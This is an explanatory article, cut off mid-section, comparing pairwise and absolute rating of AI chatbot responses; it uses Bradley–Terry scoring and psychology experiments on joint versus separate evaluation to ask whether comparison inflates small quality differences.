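# Side-by-side comparison and absolute rating of AI responses: whether comparison inflates small differences, and how to choose between them

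## How AI responses are rated and what an inflated gap would be

Developers of AI chat systems use judgments of responses to train their systems and to rank them against one another. The judgments come from people or from language models, called AI judges. Two designs are common. In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7.

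Psychologists call it joint evaluation when a person judges two or more options seen together, and separate evaluation when a person judges one option without seeing the alternative. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, reviewed many experiments in which people favored one option when they saw both and the other when they saw only one. A related finding, distinction bias, is that people who see options together tend to overpredict how much the difference will matter when they experience only one. If the same holds for AI responses, side-by-side labels could make trivial differences look like gaps in quality. Close pairs are probably common, because one language model usually generates both responses when training labels are collected, according to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025).

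### Two answers about an egg

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A is "Boil it for 10 minutes, then put it in cold water." Response B is the same sentence with "10 minutes" in bold, followed by "Enjoy your egg!" Both responses are correct and give the same instructions. They are a near-identical pair, meaning two responses whose difference in quality is zero or too small to matter to someone who reads only one of them.

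Training commonly produces differences of this sort. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes training on human preferences as largely a matter of style, and notes that modern models format their answers heavily, with lists, line breaks and emojis.

Depending on the design, the egg answers could receive any of these labels:

| Label format | What the rater sees | Possible answers | A plausible label |
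|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A and B | A or B | B |
| Choice with a tie | A and B | A, B or tie | Tie |
| Graded preference | A and B | From "A much better" to "B much better" | B slightly better |
| Two independent ratings | A or B, never both | 1 to 7 | 6 for A, 6 for B |

A single opinion could lie behind all four labels, namely that B is a touch friendlier and that it makes no difference.

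A forced choice has no tie option, so every pair gets a decisive label, meaning one that names a winner. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) gives an idea of how many pairs this can affect. Two human evaluators made forced choices between two chatbots' answers to 120 queries, while four AI judges mostly scored the answers one at a time. Depending on the judge, the two answers received the same total score on 17 to 46 of the queries.

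A tie option means raters don't have to pick a winner, but they differ in how often they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on expert judgments of aesthetic quality, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Researchers can also record a tie that the rater didn't choose. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare each pair twice, with the order reversed, and recorded "equal" whenever its preference flipped. Such a label shows that the model's choice was unstable, not that it judged the responses equally good.

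Graded preferences keep some information about the size of a difference. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, gave professional translators five options, ranging from "much better" for one side, through "about the same," to "much better" for the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" as a training signal. However, this information is often lost before training. According to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, major open-source projects first convert graded feedback into two or three categories, so "B slightly better" can become "B better."

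Ratings lose information too. On a whole-number scale, a rater who values response A at 5.8 and response B at 6.1 will give both a 6, so equal scores do not prove that the rater found the responses equally good.

### From labels to scores

Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use its scores to train the chat system. Public leaderboards score whole models instead. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Arena's *FAQ* explains that these votes determine the rankings. A model joins the leaderboard only once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

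Arena and most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of winning. As A's score rises above B's, A's probability of winning approaches 1. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

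Training or ranking runs the formula in reverse, by searching for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. With just two options, the gap is the natural logarithm of B's wins divided by A's wins. If 60 of 100 raters choose B, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. If 90 choose B, it is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. The calculation doesn't take into account how much better raters thought B was. Ninety raters who picked B for its friendly last sentence, but didn't think it mattered much, produce the same gap as ninety who spotted a factual error in A. If raters split 50 to 50 in a forced choice, the gap is zero, even though every rater picked a winner.

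Absolute ratings can train a reward model without this formula. Bansal and colleagues rescaled their ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and trained a model to predict them.

### Three meanings of "inflated"

A claim that comparison inflates the gap between the egg answers could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Raters might name a winner too often, which would raise the share of decisive labels. The cleanest way to check is to include control pairs, which are pairs of responses known to be equal in quality, and measure how often raters name a winner anyway. If a tie option is available, ideal raters would call every control pair a tie. When two responses aren't known to be equal, researchers can only check whether raters name a winner more often than the same two responses receive different scores when rated separately.

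Alternatively, raters might exaggerate the size of the difference. For example, one group might score both egg answers side by side and give A an average of 5 and B an average of 6. Two other groups, each seeing only one answer, might give A 5.9 and B 6.0. The rated difference is 1 point in joint evaluation and 0.1 in separate evaluation. Comparing these differences makes sense only if all the groups use the same scale.

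The gap might also grow in the final score, on a leaderboard or in a reward model. If two responses are equally good, the gap should be zero. Otherwise, it should be compared with the gap that labels from separate evaluation would produce. But Bradley–Terry scores and rescaled ratings are in different units, so subtracting one gap from the other is meaningless. A fairer test is to compare the two reward models on a task both can do, such as selecting a response from the same set of candidates.

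All three meanings therefore depend on a standard, either separate evaluation or verified equality. The case for separate evaluation is that a chatbot user usually reads one response. Hsee and colleagues made the same argument about shopping. A buyer compares many pianos in the store but plays only one at home, where a difference that seemed important in the store may be undetectable. They thought joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option, while separate evaluation may be better when the goal is a good experience with one option on its own. Arena offers both side-by-side comparison and a Direct Mode, in which a visitor talks to a single chosen model, much as an ordinary user would. Arena collects no votes in Direct Mode, so its rankings rest on side-by-side judgments.

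Absolute ratings are a noisy standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that one annotator had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That case is extreme, but when the same annotator scored both items in a near-duplicate pair, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in about a fifth of the pairs in that dataset. A single rater's 5 for A and 7 for B is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and a useful benchmark needs averages over many ratings.

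Verified equality avoids this problem because the right answer, a tie, is known in advance. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) generated responses that followed three formatting instructions, which a program could check. They then rewrote responses to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking the instructions. The AI judges were told to consider only the formatting, so any preference between the original and the rewrite was a mistake. The responses are equal only on that criterion, so a reader who wanted the better answer overall could reasonably prefer the less flattering one.

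Not every difference a rater perceives is inflated. Response B has bold type, which might help a cook who glances at the screen. A rater who answers "B slightly better" has accurately reported a small difference. The label becomes misleading if someone later reads it to mean that B is much better, or that users who receive B will be noticeably happier.

Joint evaluation can reveal differences that matter to a person who sees only one response. When Song and colleagues asked translators to mark errors in Chinese-to-English translations, the translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations together than when they saw one. The researchers reviewed 50 text segments from one translation system and found that many of the accuracy errors had gone unmarked when translators saw only one translation. A mistranslation harms its reader even if they never see a better version.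 The judgments of single translations were probably too lenient, so a larger difference in joint evaluation does not by itself show that joint evaluation is wrong.

### Presentation and response format

A rater who compares the egg answers and a rater who scores one of them differ in what they see and how they answer. Hsee and colleagues call the first difference evaluation mode (joint or separate) and the second evaluation scale (the kind of answer people give, such as a choice, a price or a rating). They took the distinction from the psychologists Goldstein and Einhorn, who in 1987 used the terms "response method" and "worth scale."

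Presentation and response format can be combined in four ways. Choosing between two responses requires seeing both, which is why Hsee and colleagues describe choice as a special case of joint evaluation. When people see only one response, their choice can only be a yes-or-no verdict on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained reward models on such verdicts, using a thumbs up or thumbs down from separate conversations.

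| | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Together | "B is better," "tie" or "B is slightly better." Examples: Arena votes; Song and colleagues, relative ranking | 5 for A and 6 for B, with both in view. Example: Song and colleagues, side-by-side error marking |
| Alone | Thumbs up for B, with A out of view. Example: *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | 6 for B, with A out of view. Examples: Bansal and colleagues, ratings; Song and colleagues, single-view error marking |

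A study can isolate the effect of presentation by having raters score every response and changing only whether they see the responses together or alone. It can isolate the effect of format by always showing the responses together and changing only whether raters score them or choose between them. Most AI studies instead compare scores for responses seen alone with choices between responses seen together, which changes both factors at once. Bansal and colleagues compared independent 1 to 7 ratings with choices that included an "equal" option, and Tripathi and colleagues did much the same with AI judges. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also compares ratings of single items with choices between two. In the health-checkup study, the mismatch was between people and AI judges, and the researchers caution that their results do not measure direct agreement on a shared task.

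If a study of this design finds more ties among ratings than among choices, raters who saw one response at a time may not have cared about the difference, or they may have cared but the seven-point scale was too coarse to record it. The data fit both explanations, but the first calls for showing responses separately and the second for changing the answer options.

Psychologists faced the same difficulty. In an early experiment on a dispute between neighbors, participants who saw two settlements chose the more acceptable one, whereas participants who saw settlements one at a time rated each for acceptability. Preferences reversed, but both the number of settlements shown at once and the type of answer had changed. In a later experiment, participants stated what salary they would pay a job candidate, whether they saw one candidate or two. Preferences reversed again, and because everyone had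 answered in dollars, Hsee and colleagues could attribute the reversal solely to whether participants saw the candidates together or separately.

Whether a response is rated "alone" is a matter of degree. Hsee and colleagues point out that a person who judges two options at different times may remember the earlier one and compare them. Fully separate evaluation uses different people for each option. Using different people would matter a good deal for the egg answers, because anyone who rated A in the morning would probably recognize it in B that afternoon.

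The translation experiment by Song and colleagues comes closest to separating the two factors for machine-written text. It covers three of the four combinations, and the same three annotators judged each translation in all of them. When the annotators marked errors in two translations side by side instead of one at a time, ties became more common, which is the opposite of what inflation in the first sense would produce. The single-view annotations dated from 2023 and the side-by-side ones from 2024, so something other than presentation may have contributed.

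## Psychological experiments on judging options together and alone

### Evaluability

In the experiment on job candidates' salaries in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade point average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs in the past two years. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one.

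In the averages Hsee and colleagues later published, students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered less to the experienced one ($26,800) than to the one with better grades ($32,700). The offer to the experienced candidate was $6,400 higher when students saw both, while the offer to the one with better grades was only $1,500 lower.

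Hsee argued that the students knew what a 4.9 meant at their own university but had little idea whether 70 KY programs was a lot. The attributes differed in evaluability, meaning how easily a person can judge an attribute's value without a comparison. To measure it, Hsee asked the students who had seen only one candidate how clear an idea they had of how good the grades were and how experienced the candidate was. On a scale from 1 ("I don't have any idea") to 4 ("I have a clear idea"), the answers averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

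According to the evaluability hypothesis, an attribute that is hard to judge alone carries little weight in separate evaluation and more in joint evaluation, because people can compare it across the two options. The weight of an attribute that is easy to judge alone increases less. Another of Hsee's experiments, with 116 students and two used music dictionaries, is consistent with this. Students who saw only one dictionary tended to offer more for a like-new copy with 10,000 entries than for a copy with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, while students who saw both offered more for the torn one.

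A reversal of this kind is different from an inflated gap. The two programmers were $5,900 apart in separate evaluation but only $2,000 apart in joint evaluation, and the $2,000 difference was not statistically reliable on its own. Experience counted for more in joint evaluation, and it favored the candidate with lower grades, so the gap narrowed. When two options differ in several ways, comparison can therefore increase the effect of one attribute and still shrink the overall gap.

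How easily people can judge an attribute on its own depends on what they know. Hsee and colleagues showed this by asking 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw only one applicant, with a single exam score. The researchers told some students nothing about the distribution of scores, others that the average was 1,250, and the rest that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

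| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam rated the best score only 0.71 points above the worst, a difference that could have been due to chance. Students who knew the average distinguished scores above it from those below it, but made little distinction within each group. Those who knew the full range rated the best score 5.26 points above the worst. Separate evaluation can be quite sensitive to differences if the rater knows what good and bad values look like.

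The same kind of information can remove a preference reversal. Hsee had 202 students price two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion level of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a level of 0.01%. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both players offered more for the one with cleaner sound ($228 against $204), but those who saw only one offered more for the one with larger capacity ($256 against $212). Other students, whom Hsee told that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, offered more for the cleaner sound whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177). This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the hiring study, because Hsee changed evaluability directly and kept the products the same.

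### Distinction bias

A preference reversal shows that presentation affects judgment, but not which judgment is mistaken. To test accuracy, Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked people who saw several options to predict how happy each would make someone, then compared the predictions with the feelings of people who had only one option. The predictions show distinction bias if they differ more between options than the feelings do.

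They expected joint evaluation to exaggerate differences only between values on the same side of a reference point, such as zero or a familiar average. In their theory, people who see one option judge whether it is good or bad by comparing it with the reference point, but have only a rough sense of how good or bad it is. Two values on the same side differ in degree, so they feel much alike in separate evaluation. People notice a difference in kind, between values on opposite sides, even without seeing the options together, so joint evaluation should not exaggerate it.

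The same attribute can produce a difference in degree or in kind. Returns of 2% and 20% on a stock are both gains, so they would normally differ in degree. But an investor who knows that the market returned 11% would see the 2% return as a disappointment and the 20% return as a success.

In their first experiment, Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine that they wrote poems as a hobby and were trying to sell a book of them on campus. One group considered four sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each. Four other groups each considered a single figure. Everyone used a scale from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

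| Buyers of the book | Happiness, four figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

The gap in happiness between having 80 buyers and having 240, a difference of degree, was about seven times as large in joint evaluation (5.20 points) as in separate evaluation (0.72 points). The gap between having no buyers and having 80, a difference of kind, was smaller in joint evaluation (1.68 points) than in separate evaluation (4.96 points).

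Comparison also made a decent result look worse. Students who saw only the 80 buyers expected to be happy, with an average rating of 7.14. When 80 was shown next to 160 and 240 buyers, the average rating for 80 was 3.34, on the unhappy side of the scale.

Part of this pattern could come from how people use rating scales. A student who has to place four outcomes on one nine-point scale may spread them out to show their order, which would widen the gaps at the top and leave little room between the two lowest. The ratings would then exaggerate the differences in happiness that the student expected. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real error of prediction.

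Hsee and Zhang ran a parallel study in which a professor graded the book A, B, C or D. This time the results for joint and separate evaluation were nearly identical. Students know how good a B is without seeing an A beside it, so the evaluability hypothesis predicts no difference between the two. Hsee and Zhang thought few attributes are this easy to judge alone.

Their second experiment involved real experiences. Some of the 360 students read one list of either 10 or 25 words, all negative (such as "hatred") or all positive (such as "love"), and then rated their feelings, with higher ratings meaning they felt better. Another group considered all four lists and predicted how each would make them feel. This group expected to feel worse after 25 negative words than after 10 (3.33 against 4.00), but actual readers felt about the same after either list (4.64 and 4.62). The group also expected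 to feel better after 25 positive words than after 10 (6.73 against 6.03), but actual readers felt no better after the longer list (6.27 against 6.69). They predicted the difference between 10 negative and 10 positive words almost exactly, at 2.03 points against an actual 2.07.

To test whether people are generally bad at predicting their feelings, Hsee and Zhang asked further groups to predict their reaction to one list without knowing about the others. Their predictions resembled the actual readers' ratings, which suggests that seeing the lists together caused the error.

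The third experiment tested whether distinction bias leads to worse choices. Students at a Chinese university chose between writing about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a personal success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Some chose for themselves. Others chose for strangers, knowing that the strangers would never hear of the other option. In both groups, 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate.

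Hsee and Zhang then assigned other students one of the two options. On a scale from -4 to +4, those who recalled a failure and got the larger chocolate averaged -0.71, and those who recalled a success and got the smaller chocolate averaged 2.41. The students who had chosen for strangers had expected the larger chocolate to add 2.20 points of happiness, but it gave no more pleasure than the smaller one (1.65 and 1.94). They had expected the choice of memory to make a difference of 2.71 points, but the actual difference was 4.52.

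Most of the choosers had apparently made a wrong prediction about which option would be more pleasant and acted on it. They could have predicted correctly and taken the larger chocolate for another reason, such as getting more for their effort. But when Hsee and Zhang asked another 33 participants only which option would make people happier, 66% named the failure with the larger chocolate. Another experiment, in which the options were a softer noise with an ugly picture and a louder noise with a cute one, had the same outcome.

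### Replication and forecasts of behavior

*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two experiments with 824 participants from MTurk, Amazon's online labor marketplace. The poem-book result held up for both the differences of degree and the difference of kind, but the word-list result did not, because people in joint evaluation did not consistently overpredict the effect of a longer list. The researchers concluded that support for distinction bias was mixed.

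The failure has at least two possible explanations. Participants in the replication copied and pasted the words, while the original participants read them, and the two tasks may feel different. The original effect was also small. Joint evaluation had produced predicted gaps of about 0.7 points between the shorter and longer lists, compared with 5.20 points in the poem study. The larger poem result did replicate, but participants in both conditions only imagined how they would feel, since nobody sold any books. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists no other replication of the original paper, and so no independent check of the chocolate experiment.

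Predictions of behavior provide better evidence on accuracy because researchers can check them against a count of what people did. In *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy*, Imas, Jung and colleagues (2022) paid online workers either 2 cents or 10 cents for each link they found to a picture of an exotic flower, up to 30 links. The workers didn't know that another rate existed. Some forecasters predicted average output at both rates, and others predicted it at only one.

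The higher rate raised actual output by 2.6 links. Forecasters who considered both rates predicted a rise of 8.4 links. The predictions of those who saw only one rate implied a rise of 1.9, which was not statistically different from the actual rise. Forecasters predicted a number of links and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so a habit of spreading answers across a happiness scale is a less convincing explanation for the overestimate here than in the poem study.

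In a second task, workers moved sliders on a screen for one of three rates of pay, and higher pay did not increase their output. Forecasters who saw all three rates still predicted about 9 more sliders for the first raise and 10 more for the second. The predictions of forecasters who saw only one rate implied increases of about 2 and 3.

Imas and colleagues also asked participants to act as managers and choose the most profitable of the three rates. The lowest was best, but 55% chose the middle one, and average profit was $10.41 when $12.76 was possible. This error matches the forecasts, since the middle rate would have been best if workers had responded to pay as strongly as joint forecasters expected. It doesn't prove that joint evaluation caused the losses, because every manager had to see all three rates, so there was no comparison group.

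Imas and colleagues expect joint forecasts to be more accurate than separate ones when the people whose behavior is being predicted know about the alternatives. For example, a worker who has heard that others earn 10 cents may well put in less effort for 2 cents. They also suggest that joint forecasts may be better for ranking treatments, rather than for estimating how much their effects differ. They don't settle what causes the exaggeration, which might be a contrast effect, a different sense of what counts as a large difference, or distinction bias as Hsee and Zhang describe it.

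Hsee and Zhang broadened their account in 2010. *General Evaluability Theory* addresses when people are sensitive to differences in something they care about, such as income, gas prices or temperature, and when they mispredict how sensitive they or others will be. The flower-picture forecasts are one such misprediction, since forecasters who saw both rates expected workers to respond as if they had also seen both.

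### When comparison improves judgment

Separate evaluation is a poor standard of accuracy when people miss something that matters. Hsee and colleagues review a study in which researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The groups gave similar amounts, but that doesn't mean a difference of 198,000 birds is trivial.

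In another experiment, people who saw one serving of ice cream offered more for 7 ounces that overfilled a small cup than for 8 ounces that underfilled a large one. People who saw both servings offered more for the 8 ounces. Without a comparison, people could easily see whether the cup was full but had trouble judging how much ice cream it held.

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) found in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* that joint evaluation can also counteract stereotypes. In their experiment, American college students acted as employers hiring for an arithmetic or word-search task. They learned a candidate's gender and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. They could hire a candidate or take a random person from the pool, and they earned a dollar for each correct answer their employee gave in a second round. First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but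 gender did not.

In the arithmetic task, 65% of employers who saw only a man with a score of 9 hired him, while 44% of those who saw only a woman with a score of 10 hired her. When employers saw the two together, 57% hired the woman and 3% hired the man. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers picked a below-average candidate in separate evaluation, compared with 8% in joint evaluation.

Some of that decline reflects the number of options. Employers who saw one candidate had two options and employers who saw both had three, so random choice would lower each candidate's share from one half to one third. That can't explain a fall from 65% to 3%, or the rise in the woman's share. The benefit of comparison was less clear in the word-search task, where employers took past scores into account in both conditions.

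Joint evaluation tends to exaggerate small differences of degree, such as a score of 10 against a score of 9. Here the extra attention to that difference was useful, because the score was the best guide to future performance and the alternative was to rely on gender. The employers also only had to choose a candidate, so they could hire the right one even if they greatly overestimated the value of one extra point. They might have done less well if they had been asked to predict the difference in second-round scores.

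In the Dr. Fox studies of teaching, which Hsee and colleagues discuss, students gave higher ratings to expressive lecturers who presented little substance than to duller lecturers who covered the material in depth. The psychologist Herbert Marsh suggested in 1984 that students can judge a lecturer's expressiveness from experience but have no clear standard for how much a lecture should cover. He predicted that students would judge content more accurately if they compared a high-content lecture with a low-content one.

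Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, offer a mathematical account of how a comparison can be informative and still produce an exaggerated estimate. In their model, people are unsure what an option is worth but can tell whether it is better or worse than something familiar. The two egg answers can serve as an illustration. Suppose a rater knows that answer A is worth 6 points. Before comparing, the rater's best guess is that B is also worth 6, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.5 points around a bell-shaped curve. The comparison then reveals that B is better, so the rater rules out every value below 6. The average of the remaining values is:

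6 + 0.5 × √(2/π) ≈ 6.4

If the comparison had shown that B was worse, the rater would have estimated its value at about 5.6. Neither estimate depends on how much better or worse B is. If B is really worth 6.01, the rater has overestimated the difference by a factor of 40, despite reasoning sensibly from the available information.

This simplest version of the model assumes that comparisons are never wrong. In the full version, they can be wrong, more often when two options are close in value, so average estimates do reflect the size of the difference. In both versions, the comparison matters most to a person who is very unsure of an option's value and has no effect on one who is certain. That agrees with the experiment on grades, where students needed no comparison. The model also fits the perception research that Dean and colleagues review, in which people are much better at telling which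 of two things is brighter, longer or heavier than at judging either one on an absolute scale.

### Predictions for AI responses

None of these experiments involved AI responses, so the theory only offers predictions about them. The first is that joint evaluation will make differences of degree, such as length or polish, seem larger. Suppose two chatbot answers to a question about houseplants are both correct and readable, but one is 150 words long and the other 200. A rater who sees only one of them will probably find it good and think little about its length. A rater who sees both will easily notice the difference and may give it more weight than a user would.

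The effect on a model's score depends on whether raters agree about whether more or less of an attribute is better. Hsee and colleagues limit their theory to attributes where people know which is better, such as exam scores or sound quality. Length is less clear, since some raters want detail and others want brevity. If raters were evenly split, the two answers would score equally, but a shared preference, such as for bold type, would consistently favor one side.

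Comparison should enlarge differences less for knowledgeable raters. A physician who has read hundreds of medical answers knows better than a layperson what a thorough one looks like, so the physician's separate and joint ratings should be more alike. The same should hold for raters who see examples of poor and excellent answers before they start, as with the students who knew the lowest and highest exam scores.

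The theory predicts that comparison will widen the gap between ratings little or not at all when one response contains a plain factual error that a rater can spot alone. Anyone who cooks will mark down a response that recommends boiling an egg for two minutes to get a firm yolk, without seeing a better answer. The gap might even shrink in joint evaluation, as it did between no buyers and 80 buyers, but Hsee and Zhang expect this mainly when the two options are close together compared with others on display. The gap is therefore more likely to shrink when raters see four or five responses at once than when they see two.

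The theory also predicts that joint evaluation will help raters detect errors that are visible only by contrast. Suppose one response dates a treaty to 1648 and another dates it to 1658. A rater who doesn't know the date would probably accept either response alone, but the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong and gives the rater a reason to look it up. This may be why professional translators marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations together. A larger gap in joint evaluation would then be a correction, if the rater finds out which response is right. A rater who guesses will still record a clear preference, but it is as likely to favor the wrong date as the correct one.

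## Three ways a small difference can become a decisive label

If 67% of raters choose response A over response B, comparison may have made a trivial difference seem important. Raters may also have seen the difference at its true size and made fewer random errors than they would when rating each response separately. Or they may have seen no difference worth mentioning but had to name a winner anyway. A simple model of each explanation shows what evidence would support it.

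### Noise cancels

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item varies around a typical value from one occasion to the next. A sample of handwriting may look slightly better today than yesterday. When people compare two samples, they choose whichever looks better at that moment, so they sometimes choose the worse one.

Suppose each impression is a response's true quality plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, and c is the correlation between the errors for the two responses. If c is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if c is 1, they always move together. The difference between the two impressions then has a variance of:

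2s²(1 - c)

A rater prefers A when this difference is above zero. If A's true quality is 0.2 points higher than B's, the probability is:

P(A beats B) = Φ(0.2/√(2s²(1 - c)))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With s = 1, the results are:

| Correlation between errors (c) | Variance of the difference | A seems better |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 3.0 | 54.6% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 55.6% |
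| 0.5 | 1.0 | 57.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 67.3% |

A positive correlation is likely when one person judges both responses at the same time. Thurstone's example was a judge who compares two handwriting samples while in a generous mood and sees a little more merit than usual in both. Similarly, a generous rater might value response A at 6.2 and response B at 6.0, while a strict one might value them at 4.2 and 4.0. Both put A ahead by 0.2. But if the strict rater sees only A and the generous one sees only B, B appears to be ahead by 1.8.

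A's win rate rises from 55.6% to 67.3% although the quality gap hasn't changed. The increase reflects more precise measurement rather than exaggeration. The average rated gap is 0.2 in both cases, but estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 pairs of ratings if the errors are independent and about 20 if their correlation, c, is 0.9.

The gap in Bradley–Terry scores grows from about 0.23 to 0.72 because the formula has no separate term for noise. A larger gap on a leaderboard could therefore mean only that raters were more consistent. If c were the same for every pair, all the gaps would grow by a similar proportion.

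Near-identical pairs may be an exception, since a rater who misjudges one response will probably misjudge its near copy in the same way. A gap of 0.2 with c = 0.9 produces the same win rate as a gap of 0.4 with c = 0.6. Comparison could then make a small difference between similar responses look as large as a bigger difference between dissimilar ones. We can't detect this from choices alone because, as Thurstone noted, if every pair has its own correlation, each new pair adds another unknown and the equations have no solution. He therefore assumed a constant correlation.

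Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually good impression of one item lowers the impression of the other. The errors are then negatively correlated, which moves the win rate toward 50%. He suggested, as a conjecture to test, that contrast is strong for simple things such as weights and shades of gray, and slight for complex ones such as handwriting.

### When comparing beats scoring

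Two scores show which item is rated higher, but the winner of a comparison doesn't reveal the scores. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, pointed out that this makes scores at least as informative as comparisons only if people make the same errors in both formats. They ran seven tasks on MTurk, with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned each worker to compare items or to score them. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of a worker's consecutive answers was higher.

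| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Comparing had the lower error on six of the seven tasks. Each converted comparison used two scores from the same worker, so a worker's general generosity would have canceled out there too. Direct comparison apparently reduced other kinds of error as well. The sizes of these differences are uncertain, though. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reported an advantage for comparing on all seven tasks and put the error for scoring distances at 46%, compared with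 20% in the later version.

The format with lower error per judgment isn't necessarily better overall, since a score can carry more information than a choice. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format can recover the items' true qualities. Suppose raters make n judgments about d items. If they score every item equally often, the average squared error per item is σc²d/n, where σc is the standard deviation of the error in a score. If they compare every pair equally often, the error is also proportional to d/n, but the multiplier is σ², the variance of the noise in a comparison, times a factor that depends on σ and the range of possible qualities.

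Since d/n appears in both expressions, the better format depends on the noise and not on the number of items or judgments, provided there are enough judgments. But the theory is far from precise about how much noisier scores must be before comparing is better. The bounds in the 2014 version guarantee an advantage for comparing only if the noise variance is at least 80 times higher for scores than for comparisons. Shah and colleagues advised developers to first measure the noise in both formats, using a few items with known answers.

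They also tested the two formats on three of the tasks; 100 times, they drew five workers from each group. Comparing gave more accurate estimates of distance and pitch, while scoring was marginally better for spelling mistakes. Comparing ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks. For distances, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.55 for comparing and 0.09 for scoring, where 1 is a perfect match.

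Comparing was also faster on every task, although workers gave one answer per pair instead of one per item. Comparing can still take longer in total, because a set of items contains many pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each expert rated 50 paintings and compared 612 pairs of them. The ratings took about 7 hours across all 15 experts, and the comparisons took about 108 hours.

The theory assumes that errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that every comparison produces a winner, and that both formats measure the same underlying quality. The last assumption is safe for the area of a circle, but not for the quality of a chatbot's answer. If comparison changes what raters value, reducing noise only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. For example, the tagline task has no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues counted disagreement between workers as error.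 If comparison had led all the workers to favor the longer tagline, the measured error rate would have fallen.

### Weights change

The second model drops the assumption that quality stays the same. It treats a response's quality as a weighted sum of its attributes, such as accuracy, clarity and friendliness. The rated gap between A and B is then:

w₁(A₁ - B₁) + w₂(A₂ - B₂) + …

A₁ and B₁ are the responses' values on the first attribute, and w₁ is the weight a rater gives it. Attributes on which the responses match add nothing to the gap. If comparison raises the weight of an attribute on which they differ, the gap grows. Suppose the two egg answers differ only by one point on friendliness. If friendliness has a weight of 0.1 in separate evaluation and 0.4 in joint evaluation, the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and averaging over raters will not remove the increase.

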